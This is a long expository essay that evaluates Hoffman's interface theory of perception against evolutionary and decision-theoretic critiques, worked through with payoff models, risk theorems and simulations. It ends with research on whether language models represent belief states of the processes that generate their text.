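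Hoffman replied that his team had already tested these possibilities. Consistent categories are compatible with an interface strategy, since red can reliably stand for "very little or very much." As for similarities, he said smooth encodings generally died out in simulations when they competed with encodings tuned to payoff.

But an encoding tuned to payoff can be smooth. Suppose the pond animal has a continuous range of percepts that track its payoff, and the payoff falls by one point for each level away from 50. Levels 20 and 25 will then look more alike than levels 20 and 40, as they should, but levels 20 and 80 will look identical. The animal judges similarity correctly on either side of the peak but not across it, which is roughly what Edelman's local claim allows. The simulated animals had only a few percepts, so they couldn't have shown this pattern.

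Hoffman held that selection could fail to favor true causal knowledge. The success of tools makes this harder to accept. In Scientific American, Michael Shermer argued that a rock chipped into an arrow point brings down a meal even if the hunter knows no physics. An interface theorist can reply that dragging an icon to the trash also works, but it works only because there is a dependable link between the user's action and what happens to the file. An interface without such links would be useless, so a successful one has to get at least some relations between actions and results right.

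### Are payoffs unrelated to the world's structure?

The philosopher Cailin O'Connor doubts that payoffs are unrelated to the real structure of the world. One reason to agree is that payoffs depend on how things affect the body, and slightly different amounts of water usually affect the body slightly differently.

Small perceptual errors matter much less when payoffs are orderly than when they are arbitrary. With the pond payoffs just described, which run from 0 to 50, an animal that mistakes level 40 for level 41 misjudges its payoff by one point. If each level had a random payoff in the same range, the same mistake would put it off by about 17 points on average. Random payoffs would also make learning hardly possible. Edelman draws on the psychologist Roger Shepard's theory of generalization, in which an animal that has enjoyed one apple treats a similar apple as likely to be good. This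 makes sense only if similar things tend to have similar payoffs.

Prakash and colleagues dismissed payoffs that nearly preserve real structure because they also nearly preserve countless invented structures. This reply is weaker than it looks when the structure is the order of quantities. A hundred water levels form 4,950 pairs. Suppose that every level has a different payoff, and that ranking the levels by payoff disagrees with the real order about 50 pairs and with some invented order about 50 pairs. The real and invented orders can then disagree about at most 100 pairs, or about 2% of the total. All such invented orders are therefore close to the real one, and an animal tuned to any of them would still perceive the order of the levels almost correctly.

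This argument doesn't help with payoffs that peak in the middle. Ranking levels by such a payoff puts about half of the pairs in the wrong order. Hoffman's point therefore holds for water, salt and anything else that is harmful in both excess and shortage, at least if an animal uses its percepts only to judge payoff. Neighboring levels still mostly have similar payoffs, so some information about which levels are close together is preserved.

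### Does the argument defeat itself?

If evolution has hidden the truth from us, it is hard to see why we should trust the theory of evolution, which biologists built by looking at organisms and fossils. The Psychonomic Society's *Is Interface Theory a Special Case of Q-morphs or Full-blown Solipsism?* raises this objection. It argues that if the interface theory is true, we could never know it, and that measuring the world with rulers and timers wouldn't help, because we have to perceive those too.

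Hoffman's side answers by appealing only to selection as an abstract process, an idea known as Universal Darwinism. *Debunking interface theory* (Bagwell, 2023) argues that the interface argument is self-defeating and that this answer leads to a fatal dilemma. Pendaran Roberts, commenting on Leiter Reports, objected that evolution is an empirical theory, and that if everything we observe belongs to the interface, we have never observed selection in the reality behind it and are only assuming it operates there.

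To conclude that selection scrambles the world's structure, we need to know what payoffs are like. Counting all possible payoff functions equally requires only mathematics, but it is a poor guide to real payoffs. The better evidence, such as the harm done by too much or too little oxygen, comes from observing bodies and reading instruments. If the conclusion is right, we shouldn't take those perceptions literally.

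Hoffman could instead present the argument as a reductio. He could assume that ordinary biology is true, derive the conclusion that perception doesn't show us the world, and infer that ordinary biology undermines its own evidence. This reasoning isn't self-defeating, but it would show only that at least one of the starting assumptions is false. The assumption that all payoff functions are equally likely seems a much better candidate than the assumption that objects exist in space.

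The charge extends to reasoning as well as perception. Hoffman replies that his argument applies to perception, not to logic or mathematics. Roberts quotes Hoffman and colleagues as suggesting that "perhaps selection pressures favor accurate math." This is plausible up to a point, since an animal that miscalculates expected payoffs will choose worse territories. Roberts doubts that it is enough. By the same logic as the argument about perception, selection should favor useful ways of thinking over true ones, and we can't use mathematics to check our mathematics, because the check would rely on the same reasoning that is in doubt.

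Hoffman needs a reason to treat arithmetic and perception differently. Good arithmetic is useful because 3.7 really is more than 3.2. But judging distance well seems to be useful for a similar reason, because an animal that can jump one meter will fall if it jumps for a branch two meters away. If usefulness is evidence that our arithmetic is accurate, it should be some evidence that our perception of distance is too. If usefulness isn't evidence that our arithmetic is accurate, we lose our reason to trust the theorem.

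Hoffman accepts that perception must have some connection to reality. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Donald Hoffman* episode, he said that no science would be possible if the probabilities of our perceptions were completely unrelated to those of the world. The connection he accepts is very loose, and allows infinitely many states of the world to produce a single percept. He assumes it to make science possible and doesn't derive it from natural selection.

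The philosopher Alvin Plantinga has used a similar argument since the early 1990s against naturalism, the view that there is no God or anything like God. Selection acts on behavior, and false beliefs can produce the right behavior if they come with the right desires. Someone who wants to pet a tiger, and believes that running away is the best way to do it, will survive. Plantinga concludes that if naturalism and evolution are both true, we have no good reason to think our minds are reliable, and so no good reason to believe in both naturalism and evolution. He rejects naturalism, since God could have guided evolution toward reliable minds. Hoffman instead keeps evolution in its abstract form and denies that objects in space exist independently of perception.

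The main reply to Plantinga is that such errors rarely stay useful, because people and animals use the same beliefs in many situations. Someone who thinks that running away is how to pet an animal will never tame a dog. A comment on Leiter Reports describes a similar argument by the philosopher Christopher Stephens about perception. A prey animal that sees a predator 30 feet away as only 20 feet away will flee sooner, which may save its life. The error helps if it affects only predators, but if everything looks closer than it is, the animal will also underestimate the effort of reaching its food. The reply is strongest for beliefs and percepts that guide many kinds of action, and much weaker for beliefs that make no difference to behavior.

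### No reward for accuracy as such

These objections don't refute Hoffman's starting point, which is that selection favors animals for what they do and not for accuracy itself. But it doesn't follow that selection works against accuracy. *When Does Less Information Pay?* (Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues, 2026) examined every possible encoding in a world with four equally likely states and three yes-or-no tasks.

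The theorem's main example also works with berries. Suppose that berries are red or blue and large or small, in equal numbers, and that only the red ones are safe to eat. An encoding with one percept for each color carries one bit of information and lets the animal choose correctly every time. An encoding that separates large red berries from large blue ones, but gives all the small ones the same percept, carries 1.5 bits on average and lets the animal choose correctly only three times in four. So an encoding that carries less information about the world can be more useful.

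However, the less informative encoding does better here because it makes a distinction that the other one lacks. Removing distinctions alone never helped. In 135 comparisons where one encoding kept all of another's distinctions and added more, the finer encoding allowed a higher payoff in 90 and an equal payoff in 45. A finer encoding can't do worse when distinctions use no energy, because an animal can ignore the ones it doesn't need. It can do worse if each distinction uses energy, since unused ones then waste it. Whether selection preserves a particular truth about the world therefore depends on what the animal does with it.

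## When does usefulness require tracking the world?

In the foraging models behind the interface theory, an animal only has to judge how good each option is and take the best. Real animals use the same eyes to find food, avoid predators and choose mates. They also have to respond to a bad situation once they notice it. An encoding that suits one of these purposes can be nearly useless for another.

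### Too much or too little

Dalla Riva traces one version of this objection to Barton Anderson's 2015 reply to Hoffman and colleagues. Anderson complained that they had considered only how species adapt over many generations and ignored how an animal adjusts its behavior during its own life. An animal with too much or too little water or salt has to correct the imbalance, so it needs to know which it has. Hoffman and colleagues took payoffs that peak at intermediate amounts as a reason to expect inaccurate perception, but Anderson thought such payoffs require percepts that rise steadily with the real quantity.

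If the pond animal's payoff falls by one point for each level away from 50, the interface encoding cuts the typical error in the animal's guess about payoff from 7.2 points to 3.6. But an animal with this encoding can't tell drought from flood, so it will choose correctly between digging and climbing only half the time, while the realist animal will always choose correctly.

Hoffman could reply that selection might produce one percept for "dig," one for "stay" and one for "climb." Payoffs alone would determine this encoding, but it would also preserve the order of the water levels, since digging is best when the water is low and climbing is best when it is high. So Anderson's argument shows that the payoffs of several actions, taken together, can depend on an order that can't be seen from the payoff of a single action, not that selection rewards accuracy for its own sake.

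### When another sense supplies part of the answer

An animal might also learn which way to go from some other source, such as thirst. Martínez describes a case in which a second source of information leaves perception less free to signal only how good things are, although it could seem to do the reverse.

Some bark beetles choose a tree by both its smell and the color of its bark. Martínez's model keeps the four percepts and bell-shaped payoffs of the one-cue banana game, but the cue is now the concentration of an odor. The payoff peaks at a concentration of 0.2 on dark bark and 0.8 on light bark, and the two kinds of bark are equally common. The beetle can see which kind it is facing, but its sense of smell has to encode the odor the same way for both.

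| Encoding of the odor | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Interface tuned to light bark only | 0.40 |
| Interface tuned to both kinds of bark at once | 0.44 |
| Order-preserving | 0.66 |

On dark bark, the order-preserving beetle chooses the option with the lowest-ranking percept, and on light bark it chooses the highest. Its sense of smell registers roughly how strong the odor is, and the rest of its brain determines the value of that strength.

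This comparison is unfair to the first interface beetle, because Martínez lets only the order-preserving beetle change its preferences with the bark. Suppose the beetle tuned to light bark divides concentrations above 0.5 among three percepts, according to their payoff on light bark, and has a single percept for everything below 0.5. If it can prefer the low-concentration percept when it is on dark bark, it earns about 0.62.

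Changing its preferences wouldn't help the beetle tuned to both kinds of bark. It has the same percept for 0.2 and 0.8, and if its bands are symmetrical, each percept has the same average payoff on either bark. So the harm comes from merging two concentrations that the beetle needs to treat differently. It can do without a perfect ordering as long as it can tell concentrations near 0.2 from those near 0.8.

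The advantage of preserving order also depends on how different the two situations are. Martínez finds that it disappears once the peaks of the payoff curves are less than about 0.15 apart, which is one standard deviation of the curves. The beetle then faces almost the same task on both kinds of bark, and an interface encoding does better again.

### Many goals and one way of seeing

In *Computational evolutionary perception*, the interface theorists Hoffman and Singh (2012) had already asked what happens when an animal has many goals. The animal could evolve a separate representation for each kind of action, though it would eventually need too many, or it could evolve general-purpose representations that serve several kinds of action fairly well. They thought the most realistic outcome was a small number of representations, each serving a cluster of similar actions.

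They suspected that general-purpose representations would not usually be any closer to the truth. They compared such a representation to a regression line, which fits a set of points as closely as possible. A representation that best fits many payoff functions is still fitted to payoffs, and they saw no principled reason for it to also capture the structure of the world. But they left the question open until someone had developed detailed models.

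*Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) uses simulations to answer this question. Its example is a frog that lays its eggs in moderately salty pools and hunts for larvae in fresh ones. If the frog's percepts show only how suitable a pool is for eggs, very fresh and very salty pools look the same, and the frog can't tell where to hunt. It could avoid this problem if hunger changed how pools looked to it. Berke and colleagues doubt that human perception works like this. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two equal lines still look unequal after we measure them. Psychologists call perception cognitively impenetrable if our goals and beliefs can't change how things look.

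Their simulations use a world with 11 amounts of a resource and agents that see each amount as either red or green. Each simulation ran as follows:

1. It began with 1,000 agents whose encodings were random. Only about 1% of the 2,048 possible encodings preserve order, which with two colors means having one color below some threshold and the other above it.
2. In each generation, the agents made 100 choices among 2 to 11 options. A payoff function drawn from a fixed set applied to each choice. No function always rose or always fell with the amount.
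3. An agent always knew which payoff function applied. It worked out which color was worth more under that function and chose an option of that color. Its encoding never changed.
4. Agents with higher total payoffs had more offspring on average. Each of an offspring's 11 color assignments had a 0.1% chance of flipping.

Berke and colleagues varied the number of payoff functions. For each number, they ran 1,000 simulations of 1,500 generations and recorded how often the most common encoding at the end preserved order.

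| Payoff functions in the set | Simulations won by an order-preserving encoding |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 200 | More than half |
| 2,000 | 97% |

The 8% were mostly cases in which the payoff happened to be highest toward one end of the scale, so an encoding tuned to payoff also preserved order. With 2,000 functions, 82% of all agents split the scale almost evenly, with five amounts in one color and six in the other. Another 11% had the same encoding, except that the amount at one end had the wrong color.

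Two sufficiently different goals were enough to make order matter in a second set of simulations by Berke and colleagues, which used only two functions and varied how much the payoff curves overlapped. Order-preserving encodings won about 10% of the time when the curves were nearly identical, 91% when they overlapped by half, and every time when they overlapped by about a tenth. In the first set, the functions were drawn at random and many were alike, so those results may make it seem that an animal needs hundreds of goals.

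The agents' payoff functions were also smooth, so similar amounts had similar payoffs. This is why grouping neighboring amounts works well for an agent that might face any of these functions next. Berke and colleagues acknowledge that if payoffs varied randomly from one amount to the next, they would expect no encoding to have an advantage. Their result therefore relies on the same regularity in payoffs that critics of the Fitness-Beats-Truth theorem appeal to. The accuracy involved is also very coarse, since an agent with two colors can preserve the order of 11 amounts but can't tell most of them apart.

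### When payoffs change over time

An animal with a single goal may still need a versatile encoding if the best way to reach that goal changes. In a commentary from the Psychonomic Society, a hypothetical animal has percepts perfectly tuned to conditions on Wednesday. On Thursday the best amount of a resource is 75, but the animal can't distinguish it from 25, which is a terrible amount.

We can use the pond encodings to calculate how much this matters. When the best level is 50, an interface animal that looks for blue ends up 6.25 levels away from it on average, and a realist animal that looks for yellow or green ends up 12.5 away. If the best level then moves to 75, the interface animal averages at least 25 levels away, even after learning which color is now worth most. That is not much better than the 31 it would average by choosing ponds blindly. The realist animal learns to look for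 green or blue instead and still averages 12.5 away.

*Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception?* (Angelucci, Fano and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of sparrows that eat worms. If the worms evolve to be smaller, a sparrow whose percepts are tuned to the old payoffs will keep settling for the same number of worms and go hungry. A sparrow that perceives the worms' size and number can move somewhere better.

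An earlier paper, *Evolutionary Dynamics and Accurate Perception* (Angelucci, Fano and colleagues, 2021), works out the mathematics. Two features of the environment rise and fall at slightly different rates, $x = a\cos t$ and $y = b\cos \varepsilon t$. The true payoff is $x + y - xy/I$, where a larger $I$ means the two features interact less. The interface animal always estimates that the payoff is at its starting value, $a + b - ab/I$. The realist animal perceives $x$ and $y$ as they change but ignores the interaction, so its estimate is $x + y$.

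If $a = b = 1$, $I = 4$ and $\varepsilon = 0.9$, the interface animal's estimate is perfect at the start, and the realist animal's is off by 0.25. According to the paper, the realist animal is more accurate at every later time, but the errors change gradually, so the interface animal stays more accurate for about a twelfth of the first cycle of $x$. After that, the interface animal's error grows to almost 4, while the realist animal's never exceeds 0.25. After ten cycles of $x$, both features return to where they began, and the interface animal is briefly right again.

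This model is weak evidence against interface strategies because its interface animal doesn't perceive the present at all. The payoff always depends on $x$ and $y$ in the same way, so an animal with percepts tuned to the current payoff would be right at every moment without perceiving $x$ or $y$ separately. The pond and sparrow examples are more convincing because the relation between the world and the payoff changes in them.

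Angelucci and colleagues' second model is about how much an animal should know. There are $N$ features of the environment that could matter, and the animal keeps track of $K$ of them. In each generation, $f$ harmful changes occur. Each reduces fitness by $h$ on average if the animal knows nothing about the feature involved, and knowing more features reduces the expected harm in proportion. Keeping track of features also reduces fitness, by $Kc/(N-K)$, which becomes enormous as the animal approaches complete knowledge. The best number of features to track is

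$$K = N\left(1 - \sqrt{\frac{c}{fh}}\right).$$

If $c$ and $h$ are equal, an animal should track none of the features when it faces one harmful change per generation, half of them when it faces four, and 90% when it faces a hundred. In this model, unstable surroundings can make it worthwhile to gather information that is useless today. The model doesn't compare ways of encoding that information, and Angelucci and colleagues describe their modeling as only a sketch.

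### Which distinctions an encoding must keep

Dalla Riva formalizes the simulations' lesson as a theorem. To illustrate the main ideas, suppose a pond has four equally likely states, from lowest water to highest, and the animal has two equally frequent tasks. Task A is to judge whether the pond is good. Task B is to judge whether the water is in the upper half of its range, so that the animal knows whether to climb or dig.

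| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value in task A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Value in task B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A task is a function $f$ that gives each state a value, and the task distribution gives each task a weight, which can be higher because the task is frequent or because a lot depends on it. The animal knows which task it faces and has to estimate the state's value in that task from a percept. Its best estimate is the average value of the states that produce the percept. Dalla Riva measures an encoding by its risk, which is the average squared error of these estimates over all states and tasks.

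The task distance between two states is the average squared difference between their values:

$$\sigma^2(w, w') = \mathbb{E}_f\left[(f(w) - f(w'))^2\right].$$

States 1 and 2 differ by 1 in task A and not at all in task B, so their task distance is 0.5. States 1 and 3 differ in both tasks, so their task distance is 1. Two states are separated if their task distance is greater than zero. All four states are separated from one another. If task A were the animal's only task, states 1 and 4 would not be separated, nor would states 2 and 3.

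Risk depends only on which states an encoding merges. Let $\pi(w)$ be the probability of state $w$, and let $C_x$ be the set of states that produce percept $x$, with total probability $\pi(C_x)$. The risk of encoding $p$ is then

$$R(p) = \sum_x \frac{1}{\pi(C_x)} \sum_{\{w,w'\} \subseteq C_x} \pi(w)\,\pi(w')\,\sigma^2(w,w'),$$

where the inner sum counts each merged pair once. An encoding tuned to task A has one percept for states 1 and 4 and another for states 2 and 3. Each merged pair adds $\frac{1}{0.5} \times 0.25 \times 0.25 \times 0.5 = 0.0625$, so the risk is 0.125. The next table compares this with other encodings.

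| States that share a percept | Error in A | Error in B | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 with 4, 2 with 3 (tuned to task A) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 1 with 2, 3 with 4 (order-preserving) | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 1 with 3, 2 with 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 with 4 only (tuned to the average payoff) | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| None (four percepts) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The main theorem is that risk is zero exactly when the encoding is ecologically veridical, meaning that every percept covers only states that the tasks don't separate. The squared error for a percept is the variance of the task's value among the states that produce it, and a variance is zero only if all the values are equal. The risk is therefore positive if any percept covers two separated states, because their values differ in tasks that have positive weight. Otherwise, the animal's estimates are always correct and the risk is zero.

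An animal can reach zero risk only if it has at least as many percepts as there are groups of unseparated states. In the example it needs four. When the tasks separate every pair of states, Dalla Riva also proves a lower bound on the risk of merging any of them:

$$R(p) \ge \pi_{\min}^2\,\delta,$$

where $\pi_{\min}$ is the probability of the rarest state and $\delta$ is the smallest task distance between any two states. The bound for the four states is $0.25^2 \times 0.5 = 0.031$. The smallest risk that a merge can actually produce is 0.0625, from giving one percept to states 1 and 2 and separate percepts to the others.

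The encoding tuned to the average payoff helps explain where Hoffman and Singh's reasoning went wrong. Averaged over the two tasks, the states are worth 0, 0.5, 1 and 0.5, so this encoding merges states 2 and 4. But those states have opposite values in both tasks, and their averages match only because the differences cancel. The animal always faces one task or the other and knows which, so it never has to act on the average. Berke and colleagues make the same point about an apple, whose average usefulness across all occasions won't help someone who needs to throw it at a predator now.

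### Too few percepts, or only one task

If an animal has fewer percepts than it needs for zero risk, the best encoding is the one whose merges add the least risk. With only two percepts in the example, the encoding tuned to task A and the order-preserving encoding, which is also the one tuned to task B, both have the lowest possible risk, 0.125. If task A made up 80% of the animal's tasks, the risk would be 0.05 for the encoding tuned to A and 0.2 for the order-preserving one. An animal with too few percepts therefore does best to use them for the distinctions that its most important tasks depend on. Dalla Riva suggests that a bird of prey should discriminate motion finely and ignore differences in texture among things that don't move.

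The tie also shows that selection for several tasks doesn't automatically favor the natural order of states. The task distance between states 1 and 4 is 0.5, the same as between neighbors, so these two tasks arrange the states in a ring rather than a line. In Berke and colleagues' simulations, amounts that were further apart generally had less similar payoffs across many tasks, so merging neighbors reduced payoffs the least.

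With one task, Dalla Riva's analysis supports much of Hoffman's position. If the animal only does task A, the two-percept interface tuned to that task and the four-percept encoding both have zero risk. Selection therefore favors neither, and the interface can spread only through something else, such as mutations that produce it more easily. The interface gains an advantage if the number of percepts is limited or additional percepts require more resources. With only two percepts available, the encoding tuned to A has a risk of 0, while the order-preserving one has a risk of 0.25.

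This recovers the claim that selection needn't preserve the world's distinctions, but not the Fitness-Beats-Truth theorem itself, which doesn't compare encodings. Even a single task can make every distinction useful if each state has a different value in that task.

Adding tasks never reduces the number of distinctions an animal needs for zero risk. Task A alone divides the four states into two groups, and adding task B divides them into four. Dalla Riva expects perception to become finer as a species takes up new ways of living, but only where the new tasks require it.

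### Low risk without full accuracy

Evolution may not find the best encoding. In Dalla Riva's evolutionary model, an agent's expected fitness falls in proportion to its risk, so selection lowers the average risk, while mutations partly reverse the drop. A large population settles around the best encodings that mutations can reach. These are the best encodings overall only if mutations can eventually turn any encoding into any other, and the way animals develop may rule out some of the mutations needed.

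Dalla Riva also simulated populations of 500 agents for 5,000 generations in a world with 11 states. The agents had 11 available percepts, enough to give every state its own. The simulations used six families of tasks. In the best-conditioned family, the tasks varied about equally in every direction, so no two states had similar values in most tasks. About 65% of the agents in this family ended up with a separate percept for every state, compared with about 1 in 7,000 random encodings. The share was about 15% in the next best-conditioned family and close to zero in the other four.

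Yet the average risk was low in all six families, between 0.01 and 0.05, and was highest in the family with the most accurate agents. The smallest task distance in each family explains why. It was about 1.0 in the best-conditioned family and 0.22 in the next, but 0.05 or less in the others. When two states have nearly the same value in almost every task, an agent loses so little by merging them that selection can't remove encodings that merge them as fast as mutation creates them. In the best-conditioned family, mutants that merged states were rarer but made much larger errors, which raised the average.

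So we can't infer from good performance that an agent makes every distinction its tasks call for. It may be missing many that rarely matter. Dalla Riva notes that the theorem about zero risk describes the best encodings whether they arise through natural selection or through training a neural network. The results about how populations evolve don't carry over to training in the same way.

The number of tasks per generation made little difference within each family. This is compatible with Berke and colleagues' results because Dalla Riva drew new tasks for every generation, so over time a population faced tasks from the whole family, even if each generation faced only a few. Berke and colleagues kept the same payoff functions throughout a simulation, so a population with five functions could specialize in those five.

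### What the argument depends on

The case for accurate perception assumes that an animal's encoding stays fixed when its task changes, that the animal has enough percepts, and that its tasks are varied. If an animal could change its encoding instantly and with no drawbacks, it could use a different interface for each task, and Hoffman's argument would apply to each task separately. Berke and colleagues therefore present their argument as conditional, since psychologists still dispute how far goals can alter perception. Some experiments seemed to show that hills look steeper to people wearing heavy backpacks. The effect vanished when experimenters gave participants another explanation for the backpack, which suggests that participants had been guessing what the experimenters wanted. Attention probably adjusts perception to the task somewhat, and Dalla Riva expects this to leave an animal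 with coarser percepts than a completely fixed encoding would.

Hoffman and Singh suggest that an animal could have several specialized representations instead of a single veridical one, but together these may still track the truth. Suppose that the pond animal has one pair of percepts tuned to task A and another pair tuned to task B, and has both all the time. Neither pair distinguishes all four states, but the two together do, because each state has its own combination of values in the two tasks. An animal that could combine them would have all the information that a single veridical encoding provides. Specialized representations obscure differences between states of the world only if there are too few of them or the animal can't use them together.

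The variety of tasks probably differs widely between species. Berke and colleagues allow that the interface theory might fit a dung beetle that has only one use for its ball of dung. A person might burn a branch, walk with it or knock down an apple with it, and can think of uses that no ancestor had. Perception also has many dimensions, such as color and size. Berke and colleagues point out that if these outnumbered an animal's tasks, each dimension could specialize in one task, so the tasks must far outnumber the dimensions for usefulness to require tracking the world.

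Dalla Riva's measure of risk also requires more accuracy than many decisions do. Risk is positive whenever the animal misjudges a value, but an animal choosing between two territories needs to know only which is better. Merging two states does no harm in practice if it never changes which option the animal picks. More merging may therefore survive real selection than the theorem suggests.

Defenders of the interface theory could accept all these results and still maintain, as they do in the Psychonomic Society's *Exploring the interface theory of perception*, that space, time and objects are the wrong terms for describing reality. Dalla Riva's theorem can't refute this, because it treats the states of the world as a list and assumes nothing about what they are like. An encoding could give every state its own percept and still represent none of the real relations between them. But the theorem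 applies whatever the states are. If two states require different actions in some of an animal's tasks, an animal that can't tell them apart will sometimes do the wrong thing.

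## Must a good predictor or a good agent model its world?

An animal with many tasks needs percepts that distinguish many states of the world. In its first phase of training, a language model has only one task, predicting the next token. Some skeptics conclude that it can only be tracking patterns in text.

Levinstein and Herrmann quote two statements of this view. Emily Bender and colleagues wrote in 2021 that a language model is a "stochastic parrot," which combines words according to statistics and "without any reference to meaning." They argued that its text can't be based on a model of the world or of the reader, because its training never involved sharing thoughts with a listener. Murray Shanahan accepted in 2022 that a language model contains knowledge, but only as an encyclopedia does. He wrote that the model's internal mechanisms "cannot in themselves be sensitive to the truth" of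 the sentences it predicts.

### Accuracy as a means to prediction

Levinstein and Herrmann's reply draws on decision theory. An ideal decision-maker cares only about utility, a measure of how much it values each outcome. But it can't work out which option has the highest expected utility without credences about the world, and inaccurate credences will usually lead it to worse options. Their profit-seeking investor depends on credences in the same way.

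Arithmetic shows how the same could hold for text. Suppose a model must continue "17 × 24 =" and has never seen this product. If it spreads its probability evenly over the 900 three-digit numbers, its loss is $\ln 900$, or about 6.8. If it can multiply and gives 408 a probability of 0.95, its loss is about 0.05 whenever the writer got the answer right. Training will therefore favor weights that make the model better at multiplication, although the loss measures only how well the model's predictions match the text.

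Inaccurate representations are sometimes more useful than accurate ones. Levinstein and Herrmann cite evolutionary models in which organisms benefit from misjudging the payoffs of their interactions with others. They suggest studying language models by looking for the latent variables a model uses, which are quantities it never observes but that help it predict what it does observe. Someone predicting coin tosses, for example, might estimate how biased the coin is. We can use the mathematics of prediction to work out which latent variables an ideal predictor would need.

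### Histories with different futures

A hidden Markov model moves among states that an observer can't see and emits a symbol with each move. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses a small one that repeatedly emits a 0, then a 1, then a 0 or 1 at random. It has three hidden states: Z, from which it emits 0; O, from which it emits 1; and R, from which it emits either with equal probability.

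An observer who knows these rules, but not where in the cycle the system is, starts with a credence of 1/3 in each state. Suppose the first symbol is 1. State Z could not have produced it. State O would certainly have produced it and moved on to R, which gives R a weight of $1/3 \times 1 = 1/3$. State R would have produced it half the time and moved on to Z, which gives Z a weight of $1/3 \times 1/2 = 1/6$. Dividing by the total, 1/2, leaves a credence of 2/3 in R and 1/3 in Z. In general, if $\eta$ is the row of credences and $T^{(x)}$ is the table of probabilities for emitting symbol $x$ and moving from each state to each other state, the new credences are

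$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}},$$

where multiplying by $\mathbf{1}$, a column of ones, adds up the weights. Shai and colleagues call the row of credences a belief state.

| Symbols so far | Z | O | R | Probability that the next symbol is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
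| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The histories 10 and 01 lead to the same prediction for the next symbol, but a predictor that merges them loses information it needs for the symbol after that. Suppose the next symbol is 0 in both cases. After 010 the system must be in Z, so the next symbol is certain to be 0, while after 100 it must be in O, so the next symbol is certain to be 1. A predictor that had merged 10 with 01, and kept no other record of the past, could not tell these cases apart. Because they are equally common, it could do no better than give 0 and 1 equal probability, for a loss of one bit where an ideal predictor has none.

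The same reasoning applies to any two histories that give different probabilities to some future sequence of symbols. The difference may not affect the next symbol, but it will eventually affect a later one, and a predictor that no longer distinguishes the two histories will then do worse. This is a form of separation in which possible continuations replace tasks.

The argument doesn't show that a predictor must recover the mechanism that produced the data. Shai and colleagues point out that infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same stream of symbols. If the system had two versions of state R that behaved identically, a perfect predictor could treat them as one.

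The argument also applies most directly to a network that reads one symbol at a time and remembers the past only through its internal state. Most language models are transformers, which can look back at every earlier token for each prediction. A transformer could ignore the difference between 10 and 01 at one point and recover it later by looking back at those tokens. Shai and colleagues therefore test the hypothesis that transformers represent belief states, rather than assuming it.

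### Belief states in trained networks

For their first test, Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on data from a process with three hidden states and three symbols. Each belief state can be drawn as a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one hidden state. For this process the points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The researchers used linear regression, a simple kind of probe, to predict the correct belief state for each sequence from the 64 activations in the network's final layer.

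The predicted points reproduced the fractal. The pattern appeared gradually during training, and it still appeared when the researchers fitted the regression to a fifth of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states so that each sequence had the wrong one, the regression put every point near the center of the triangle, so it was not simply finding a fractal that would turn up in any large set of numbers.

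But in this process, different belief states always give different predictions for the next symbol, so the network might have been representing only those predictions. The second test used a process that emits two random digits and then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-symbol prediction. The researchers measured the distance between each pair of belief states and the distance between the corresponding points recovered from the network. The true distances accounted for 95% of the variation in the recovered ones, compared with 31% for differences in next-symbol predictions.

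For the second process, the full pattern appeared only when the researchers combined the activations from all the layers. That makes sense, since the last layer only has to produce the next prediction. They also mention a transformer with hand-set weights that solves this task perfectly without arranging its belief states linearly. So good prediction doesn't require the linear arrangement that training happened to produce.

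These networks were tiny, and the researchers didn't check whether the networks used the belief states. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) interprets attention, which combines information from different tokens in a transformer, as a way of building up this pattern. The strongest evidence so far about ordinary language models comes from *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), in which Balcells, Lee and colleagues gave six openly available language models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models. They had newly designed 30 of the hidden Markov models, so those were unlikely to be in the training data. The language models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then leveled off.

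Linear probes trained on later positions recovered the belief states well, accounting for 83% to 99% of the variation at the best layer, depending on the model and the process. Some of this success would have been possible without belief states, since sequences in which each letter depended on at most the one before also gave surprisingly high scores for most of the processes. But the real sequences scored higher for most of them, and in two of the four families of processes the activations held more information about belief states than the next-letter probabilities could supply.

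Balcells and colleagues then shifted a model's activations over the last ten letters, from the current belief state toward one that a different sequence would have produced. The model's predictions moved toward those appropriate to the new belief state, and inserting a random belief state had no such effect. This is good evidence that the models use these states, but every belief state includes a prediction for the next letter, and that part alone might have caused the change. It is still unclear whether the rest of the belief state influences predictions further ahead. The researchers had also selected processes that the models could predict well, so the results don't show how often language models form belief states in general.

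Text often has several authors or speakers, each with their own hidden state. In *Beliefs in Feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on the combined record of two simple simulated agents that responded to each other's actions. If both agents have three hidden states and the one whose action carries over to the next step has three possible actions, tracking every combination takes 26 dimensions, while tracking each agent separately takes 10. The transformers tracked the agents separately. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) had found the same for processes that don't interact. When the researchers replaced the network's belief state about one agent, its predictions moved about 98% of the way to the correct predictions for the new belief state. The replacement worked less well for some other processes.

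### Facts that leave no trace in text

The belief states in these experiments assign probabilities to the possible hidden states of whatever produced the symbols. Ordinary text is produced partly by the world and partly by the people who write about it, and what they write depends on what they believe.

Suppose Ana's letters show that she thinks her train leaves at nine, when it really leaves at eight. To predict how she will finish "My train leaves at," a model has to use Ana's belief, because the timetable would give the wrong answer. The real departure time becomes useful if the model also has to predict the railway's announcements or a later letter about how she missed the train. An ideal predictor of all this text would keep track of both the real time and the time Ana believes.

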